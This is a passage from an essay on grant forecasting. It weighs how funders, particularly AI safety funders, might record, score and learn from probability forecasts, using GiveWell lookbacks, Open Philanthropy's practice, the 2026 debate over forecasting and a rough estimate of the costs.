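Further adjustments, mainly for deaths prevented after the age of five, bring this to 4,300. By the lookback, GiveWell had good figures for enrolment and cost, but the other inputs still came from models, surveys and an older trial. It now thinks 24% of the children would otherwise have missed the vaccines. If the true share is 20%, the estimate of 7,900 is a fifth too high. GiveWell says it has made little progress on working out this share.

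Some of the improvement also comes from a changed assumption. GiveWell thinks vaccines prevent some deaths from diseases they don't target. In 2020 it assumed 0.5 such deaths for each death prevented directly, and it now assumes 0.75. That change alone raises the estimated total of deaths prevented by a sixth, and GiveWell describes the evidence for it as limited.

On 9 July 2025, GiveWell announced that all its funding for New Incentives, about $120 million, had prevented or would prevent about 27,000 deaths. On 21 July it found that it had mistakenly calculated this figure using the costs it expected when it made the grants, instead of the actual costs, which were lower. The corrected figure was about 45,000.

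GiveWell found the error after a reader did a rough check and concluded that 27,000 was too high. Vicky, a research associate at GiveWell, replied that the reader had used one year's enrolment, 1.5 million children, when the grants would cover about 6.3 million by 2026. The reply was fair, but the exchange prompted GiveWell to recheck its numbers, and it found that 27,000 was too low. GiveWell also decided that the original comparison had been misleading because it included money the charity hadn't spent and babies it hadn't enrolled, so the lookback now concentrates on the first grant.

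GiveWell had originally expected the $120 million to avert about 17,000 deaths, so a forecast of "more than we expected" would have been true both before and after the correction on 21 July. A forecast of "between 20,000 and 35,000" would have been true for twelve days and then false. Forecasts about an estimate are safer with a wide margin, and the log should record which version of the estimate will be used to score them.

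The dispenser lookback took a little longer to go out of date. In September 2025 GiveWell thought that about 3.7 million people a year were using the chlorine. By February 2026, according to GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 25*, independent surveys had lowered the figure to roughly 2 million. If deaths averted fall in proportion, the 1,900 in the table should be nearer 1,000. The vitamin A estimates have also changed again. GiveWell puts its most recent grant to Helen Keller Intl at 25 times its benchmark, after a lookback that gave between 2 and 11 times for the Nigerian states. It attributes the rise to choosing locations more precisely, so the new figure doesn't show that the old grant did better than the lookback found.

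The lookback on malaria nets used the most direct evidence. Net campaigns reached different provinces of the Democratic Republic of Congo at different times. GiveWell's *Podcast Episode 29* describes how researchers treated this as a natural experiment and compared the risk of death among children born at different times relative to their local campaign. The campaigns seemed to cut the risk by around a quarter, close to what GiveWell had assumed. Something else could have changed in each province when its campaign arrived, but this comparison is still much better evidence than putting new guesses into the old model.

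AI safety has nothing like these surveys, and no agreed unit of impact such as deaths averted. GiveWell works in a field with decades of randomised trials, and its estimates for two grants still changed by factors of about two and five. An AI safety funder's estimate of how much a grant had reduced the risk of catastrophe would deserve much less trust. Scoring a forecast against that estimate would mostly test whether the funder's opinions had stayed the same.

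### Chains of smaller forecasts

One proposed fix is to forecast each step between awarding the grant and achieving its purpose. For a team building a tool to detect deception in AI models, the steps might look like this. The probabilities are invented, and each is conditional on the previous step having happened.

| Step | Forecast | True frequency | Grants that reach this step, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
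| The team releases a working tool | 80% | 70% | 100 |
| An AI company uses it on a new model | 50% | 40% | 70 |
| The company changes the model because of what the tool shows | 40% | 30% | 28 |
| An outside test finds the changed model less deceptive | 30% | 20% | 8 |

A chain like this shows where a project failed. The dispensers were installed successfully but weren't used as well, so GiveWell knew what to investigate. To write a chain, the grantmaker also has to record the second factor that a milestone forecast leaves out.

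But small errors multiply across the steps. Each forecast in the table is only 10 points too high, yet together they give a 4.8% chance of full success when the true chance is 1.7%. The later steps are also the hardest to learn about, because most projects never get that far. Out of 100 grants, the funder can score 100 forecasts of the first step but only about eight of the last, although the last step is closest to the outcome the funder wants.

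The chain also covers only one route to impact. After the five lookbacks on government programmes, Salisbury advised against relying too heavily on a specific sequence of events, because governments' priorities change all the time. GiveWell now spends less time modelling such grants and more time assessing whether the grantee has a good relationship with the government. The same probably applies to AI policy work, which also depends on changing governments' minds. Chains seem better suited to technical projects, where the tool has to exist before anyone can use it.

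### Asking a future panel

A funder can instead forecast how informed people will later judge the grant, for example "30% that in 2031 a panel of three named researchers puts this grant in the top fifth of our 2026 grants." The panel can consider harms, lucky accidents and what would probably have happened without the grant, so the funder doesn't have to foresee them. Muehlhauser notes that human judges could make almost any vague forecast precise enough to score, though this would often be too expensive.

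Verdicts can change for reasons unrelated to the grant. In September 2025, GiveWell said it probably wouldn't make the dispenser grant at its full size again. One main reason was that it had less money than expected relative to its opportunities, and had raised its minimum standard from 5–8 times its benchmark to about 10 times. A forecast of "we will say we'd make this grant again" could have failed even if every dispenser had been in daily use.

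The Tanzanian grant had the same problem. GiveWell recorded three forecasts with it in 2019, at 40%, 35% and 5%, all about whether Results for Development or one of its programmes would be among GiveWell's top charities at the end of 2023. None came true, which gives a good Brier score of 0.095. But GiveWell thinks the grant went well and would make it again. The forecasts scored well because GiveWell was right to doubt that it would award top-charity status, and they didn't cover how many children got their medicine.

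Asking the panel to rank grants made in the same year keeps the standard from shifting, since a tighter budget affects all of them. The panel's own errors are harder to remove. Suppose half of a set of grants are good, and the panel judges each one correctly 75% of the time. A forecaster who knew which grants were good could do no better than to give the good ones a 75% chance of a favorable verdict and the bad ones 25%, for a Brier score of about 0.19. Guessing 50% for every grant would score 0.25, which is not much worse, so the panel's mistakes would hide most of the forecaster's skill.

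Funders can measure part of the error in judges' verdicts by giving a sample of grants to two panels that don't talk to each other. If the panels often disagree, scoring forecasts against their verdicts can't tell funders much. Agreement would be less conclusive, because AI safety is a small field and both panels might share its current fashions. The judges also shouldn't have seen the forecasts or worked for the grantee, which may rule out many of the people who know the research best.

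### Scoring again after two, five and ten years

Since estimates and opinions change, a funder could score the same grant at several fixed dates. Julie Faller of GiveWell suggests matching the date to when the funder expected the benefits. A funder can review a programme that hands out nets soon afterwards, but should wait longer for one meant to get a government to take over a service, to see whether the government keeps providing it. Faller also sees value in reviewing early, since a funder that waits will keep repeating its mistakes.

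Two years after making an AI safety grant, a funder can see whether the team hired people and released its work. After five years, it can check whether anyone outside the team still uses the work. After ten, it can ask whether the work seems to have reduced any danger, or whether the field now considers it a dead end or a mistake. The funder should record its forecasts for all three dates when it makes the grant. Otherwise the later forecasts will reflect what staff learned from the earlier scores.

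Scoring a grant at three dates may tempt the funder to publish only the best score. Suppose a mediocre grant has a 20% chance of looking good at each date, independently of the others. It then has a 49% chance of looking good at least once, so a funder that publishes only the best score could make nearly half of its mediocre grants look successful, much as medical researchers once could by choosing among outcomes. The funder should therefore commit to publishing every score, including those that later ones replace. GiveWell's September 2025 figure for the dispensers is useful partly because readers can see how far off it was.

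Someone also has to do the ten-year scoring. The Long-Term Future Fund closed before its first grants were ten years old. A funder that promises such a score could give a copy of its log to a university or another funder, with enough money set aside to pay for the review.

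## Do the records change decisions, and are they worth the time?

Scoring the same grant three times over ten years takes staff time, which is hard to justify unless the forecasts improve later decisions. Open Philanthropy said it had found forecasting useful for its own decisions, but no funder seems to have published an example of a grant it approved, rejected or resized because of a forecast its staff had recorded. When a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked in 2022 how forecasts affected Open Philanthropy's grant decisions, Prieto wasn't sure and deferred to the people who made those decisions, but thought they treated forecasts as just one piece of evidence.

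Most of these forecasts took seconds or minutes, so investigators probably learned little from making them. Thinking for longer only helps if it could change the decision. Suppose a $500,000 grant is worth $1 million if the project succeeds and nothing if it fails. The funder should then make the grant if the chance of success is above 50%. The investigator's first guess is 55%, and two more hours of research are equally likely to move it to 65% or 45%. If it falls to 45%, the funder avoids an expected loss of $50,000, so the research is worth $25,000 on average. If the first guess were 90% and research could only move it to 80% or 100%, the funder would make the grant anyway and the two hours would be wasted.

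### Learning from scores

According to Prieto, Open Philanthropy hoped that checking old forecasts would make staff better at predicting what grants would achieve. The best evidence that people can improve comes from the Good Judgment Project, which randomly assigned some volunteers to a course on estimating probabilities. Welton Chang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the course took less than an hour and improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% in each of four years.

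A 10% improvement would have cut Open Philanthropy's score from 0.217 to about 0.195, making its advantage over always guessing 50% about two thirds larger. That would be well worth an hour of training. But the volunteers were forecasting world politics, mostly only a few months ahead.

Grantmakers get much less practice. Suppose an investigator writes 50 forecasts a year, all at 70%, and only 60% of the events happen. A funder would need about 170 scored forecasts for an 80% chance of detecting the overconfidence. Writing that many would take more than three years, and the funder would then have to wait for the last ones to come due. This may partly explain why Open Philanthropy's staff didn't seem to get more accurate over time.

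Skill at forecasting one kind of question may not carry over to another either. The chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, writes in *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop* that superforecasters and typical experts have often underestimated AI progress. So a grantmaker who practised on elections could still be poor at forecasting AI safety projects.

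A funder can at least train new staff straight away, since the course doesn't depend on grant results. It can also get some feedback sooner by adding one or two forecasts that can be scored within six months, such as whether the team will make its first hire. Investigators will mostly learn about timetables from these, not about which research matters.

People can also learn from mistaken expectations they never wrote down. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger writes that people who expected very powerful AI soon had predicted recent progress much better than he had. For several years he had half expected progress to slow. The organisation's leaders now pay more attention to the possibility that such AI is close. Comparing expectations with events seems to have affected strategy, but nobody can check how far off Berger's expectation was because it was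 implicit.

### Putting numbers on a disagreement

Forecasts could also help before the funder makes a grant. Suppose an investigator writes that a team will "probably" keep its lead researcher, and the approver agrees. If they each write down a number, they may find that the investigator means 85% and the approver means 45%, because the approver has heard the researcher is looking for another job. They can then discuss this before committing the money, and they benefit even if nobody ever scores the forecast.

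The director of the Swift Centre, a forecasting consultancy, thinks most of the value of forecasting lies in revealing disagreements. In *Why Forecasting Fails Decision Makers*, the director argues that officials benefit from discovering that two people in the same room are 40 points apart, but don't care whether a forecaster is 2% more accurate. A Founders Pledge employee heard something similar while investigating a grant to set up forecasting at a security think tank. Almost everyone the employee spoke to thought the process made people ask better questions and bring disagreements into the open, and saw accurate forecasts as a side effect.

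This is plausible, but the evidence is testimony, mostly from people who work on forecasting or are interested in it. A researcher who took part in the 2026 debate about forecasting is planning a randomised trial of how forecasts affect decisions, which would provide much better evidence.

Open Philanthropy's process also wasn't well designed to reveal disagreements. As Prieto describes it, nobody asks the approver for a numerical forecast. GiveWell did better with its pesticide grant by recording separate forecasts from two staff members.

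### Fairness to grantees

A recorded forecast can protect a grantee from unfair blame. If a team misses a target that the funder gave a 30% chance, the funder expected the miss and shouldn't treat it as strong evidence that the team did badly. Without the number, a new programme officer handling the renewal might assume that everyone expected success. The protection is partial, since recorded odds don't eliminate outcome bias. The team also can't appeal to a forecast it has never seen, and Open Philanthropy kept most of its forecasts private.

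Publishing forecasts and scores would let outsiders check them, but it could hurt grantees. In *Measure is unceasing*, Sempere (2021) considered five ways to publish evaluations of the Long-Term Future Fund's grants, from releasing everything to releasing only the summary. One option in between was to leave out the most embarrassing evaluations. Sempere chose to publish the summary and two evaluations, one of a fairly public figure and one of a person who had been asked for permission, because this seemed the least risky.

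Some of the negative judgements could have been wrong, and a mistake could have done a grantee disproportionate harm. Sempere shared the full version with some of the fund's managers, and some of them found it at least somewhat useful. After the summary came out, one grantee from 2019 offered to have their evaluation published. A funder could ask every grantee for permission, but those who had done well would probably agree more often, so the published evaluations would overstate how well grantees did overall.

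People also disagree about which organisations should publish evaluations. In *Re: CEA should prioritize sharing evaluations publicly*, a discussion about the Centre for Effective Altruism, one participant thought publishing mattered most for groups that claim to be extremely cost-effective and ask the public for a lot of money. Another thought effective altruism charities should meet at least the standards of similar charities elsewhere. On the first view, the Long-Term Future Fund, which took donations from the public, had a stronger duty to publish than a foundation with one main donor.

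Funders can avoid most of the harm by publishing only combined results. Coefficient Giving made more than 200 technical AI safety grants in 2025. Three forecasts per grant would have produced over 600 forecasts, enough to publish a useful calibration table and Brier score without identifying any grantee.

### Forecasting to win approval

The Brier score encourages honest forecasts only if the forecaster cares solely about the score, and a grant investigator may also want the grant approved. Suppose she believes a project has a 60% chance of success but writes 85%. Exaggerating might help get the grant approved, and it worsens her expected score on that forecast by the square of the exaggeration, 0.25², or about 0.06. Averaged over 100 forecasts, that is a loss of about 0.0006, which is too small to notice.

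A funder could hide the forecasts from the approver until after the decision. That would remove the temptation, but also the chance to discuss disagreements. It seems better to have the approver write down a probability before seeing the investigator's. The investigator couldn't directly influence that number, though the rest of the write-up may still be too optimistic.

Investigators can also protect their scores by choosing safe questions. A funder can limit this by requiring every investigator to answer one or two standard questions, such as whether the team will produce its main output on time. Standard questions also make comparisons between investigators fairer, although some investigators' grants will still be harder to predict.

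Scoring forecasts needn't discourage risky grants. An honest forecaster who gives a long shot a 10% chance expects a Brier score of 0.09, compared with 0.24 for a project with a 60% chance, and lower scores are better. Investigators have more reason to avoid long shots if their managers judge them by how many of their grants succeed. A project with a 10% chance of doing 100 units of good is worth more on average than one with a 90% chance of doing 5 units, but it will usually fail.

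However, when a project succeeds unexpectedly, its forecast score can mislead a manager who looks at that score alone. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Berger, whose wife joined the MATS staff in December 2025, counts it among the funder's most important grantees. MATS now takes around 100 people at a time, and it reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. If an investigator had given that growth a 5% chance in 2019, the forecast would have scored 0.90, which is close to the worst possible score.

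Berger expects some pressure towards caution as the organisation grows and works with more donors, but wants it to keep making bets that seem odd. Staff will be more willing to record a low probability for such a bet if they know nobody will judge them on a single score.

### Judging the reasoning or the result

In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had students choose a product to support, told them it was doing badly, and asked how much more to invest in it. Students who expected to be judged on how they made the decision (process accountability) put less additional money into the product than those who expected to be judged on the result (outcome accountability). A grantmaker deciding whether to renew a disappointing grant faces much the same choice.

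In forecasting, judging people on results can work better than judging them on their reasoning. Chang and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned over a thousand forecasters in a ten-month tournament to be judged on accuracy, reasoning or both. Those judged on accuracy forecast better than those judged on reasoning, and the gap grew over time. But those judged on reasoning shared more useful knowledge with others. Forecasters judged on both were more accurate than those judged only on reasoning, and shared knowledge better than those judged only on accuracy.

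The tournament's forecasters got results within months, while an AI safety grantmaker may wait years. Until enough results arrive, a funder mostly has to judge the reasoning. It can check whether the investigator looked up how similar projects had done, considered why the grant might fail and explained the forecast. It can give scores more weight once there are enough of them to outweigh luck.

### The 2026 dispute over forecasting

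In 2026 a former top-ranked forecaster on the prediction site Manifold, who goes by Marcus on the forum, argued that donors should stop paying for forecasting projects. Whether funders should forecast their own grants is a separate question, but some of the arguments apply to both.

In *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It*, Marcus estimates that effective altruist donors have spent nearly $100 million on forecasting. Marcus can point to hens freed from cages and lives saved from malaria as results of other grants, but sees no case where a forecast led to a demonstrably better decision. Most of the money went to platforms, tools and research, not to forecasts on important questions. Marcus thinks people keep funding the field partly because forecasting is an enjoyable game that feels productive.

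The Swift Centre's director agreed that the field had spent too much on platforms and research, but denied Marcus's claim that the centre had received millions, which Marcus promised to correct. The director also said the centre had advised AI companies and a British minister's team, and blamed the lack of results on donors' failure to fund that kind of work.

The most relevant example for funders comes from the chief executive of the Forecasting Research Institute. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, participants predicted that AI would soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks. The chief executive said this partly inspired Open Philanthropy to invite proposals for better benchmarks. A forecast therefore seems to have influenced what a funder paid for, but it was about AI progress, not the outcome of a grant, and the account comes from the organisation that produced the forecast.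 The chief executive also said that much of the institute's other influence was confidential, and admitted that forecasting research was still far from what they had hoped for.

Marcus also suggested that asking three smart people for their opinions would be more useful than consulting a crowd. The researcher planning the randomised trial replied that this is a kind of forecasting, and that research has shown how to do it better. In the researcher's data on predictions of social science results, averaging several people's forecasts cut the squared error by about 60%, and five forecasts gave much of the benefit. A funder could ask five colleagues for a quick numerical forecast. The gain would probably be smaller if they had all read the same write-up, because they would tend to make the same mistakes.

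Marcus's demand for evidence of better decisions applies to funders' internal forecasts too, and funders haven't met it. But internal forecasts don't have to improve decisions nearly as much as a platform does to be worthwhile, because they take only a few minutes of an investigator's time, while a platform costs millions of dollars a year.

In the comments on the LessWrong version of *Forecasting is Way Overrated and We Should Stop Funding It*, an organiser of an annual AI forecasting survey called the decision to run it again "borderline." The organiser reported spending 18 hours setting up the 2026 edition, and guessed that others had spent 20 to 60. Hundreds of people take part each year, and the organiser wanted to find out who predicts AI progress well.

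### The end of the Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving was one of the main funders of the projects in this dispute. According to a commenter, its Forecasting Fund granted $15.9 million in 2025. The fund had also invited proposals for AI tools that improve forecasting and reasoning, with a planned budget of $8 million to $10 million. On 25 February 2026, less than three weeks after applications closed, Coefficient Giving announced in its *Request for Proposals* that the fund was winding down and would probably support fewer projects than planned.

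The announcement gives no reason for the closure, and Berger doesn't mention it in his annual letter, published two weeks later. The closure shouldn't be taken as evidence that forecasting doesn't work, since Coefficient Giving says it still makes important forecasting grants through other funds, including its AI fund. One commenter thought this would improve the grants, because forecasting projects would have to meet the same standards as other work.

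Internal forecasting seems to continue, since the fund's page still describes it in the present tense. But the description may be old, because Coefficient Giving keeps the page online as a record of a closed fund. In 2023 Open Philanthropy hired one person to lead both its forecasting grants and its internal forecasting. The fund has since closed, and the organization hasn't announced who now runs the internal forecasting, so there is some reason to worry about who looks after the log.

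### What 100 grants would cost

Here is a rough estimate, based on guessed times, for a funder that makes 100 grants and records five forecasts for each, or 500 in total. The quick version resembles Open Philanthropy's process. The careful version adds a second forecaster and an independent check of one forecast in five.

| Task | Quick version | Careful version |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator writes the forecasts | 3 minutes each, 25 hours | 15 minutes each, 125 hours |
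| Approver adds a probability | None | 6 minutes each, 50 hours |
| Investigator settles the forecasts | 6 minutes each, 50 hours | 15 minutes each, 125 hours |
| Colleague checks 100 of them | None | 15 minutes each, 25 hours |
| Someone maintains the log and charts | 15 hours | 50 hours |
| **Total time** | **90 hours** | **375 hours** |
| **Cost at $150 an hour** | **$13,500** | **$56,250** |

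In early 2026 Coefficient Giving advertised a grants associate job at $123,000 a year. With 40% added for benefits and overheads, that comes to roughly $100 an hour. The table uses $150 because investigators and approvers are usually more senior. Five forecasts per grant may also be too many. Open Philanthropy averaged about one forecast per $1 million, though this varied a lot between grants.

Whether recording forecasts is worthwhile depends heavily on the size of the grants. Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants in 2025 came to $157 million, an average of just under $800,000 each. For 100 grants of that size, even the careful version would cost about 0.07% of the money granted. It would pay for itself if it had a 7% chance of stopping one useless grant, assuming the funder could spend the money well elsewhere.

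The Long-Term Future Fund's grants averaged about $43,000. Recording forecasts for 100 grants of that size would cost about 0.3% of the money granted using the quick version and 1.3% using the careful one. To pay for itself, the careful version would have to prevent more than one useless grant among the 100. The fund's managers were also already overwhelmed with applications.

When grantmakers are scarce, the time they spend on records also matters more than its financial cost. The careful version takes more than nine working weeks, which is enough to investigate about 19 more grants if each takes 20 hours. The quick version takes as long as four or five investigations.

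AI could reduce the time these records take. *How We Use AI to Speed Up Our Work* (Webster, 2026) describes a tool that gathers information about a grant and drafts the write-up, built by a member of Coefficient Giving's farm animal welfare team. A similar tool could suggest events to forecast and remind staff when they come due, though investigators should still choose the probabilities themselves. Webster also warns that AI can make people feel faster when they are only producing more text.

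A small fund could save the careful version for its ten closest decisions, which a better estimate is most likely to change, and use the quick version for the other 90. That would take about 120 hours and cost around 0.4% of the money it gives away.
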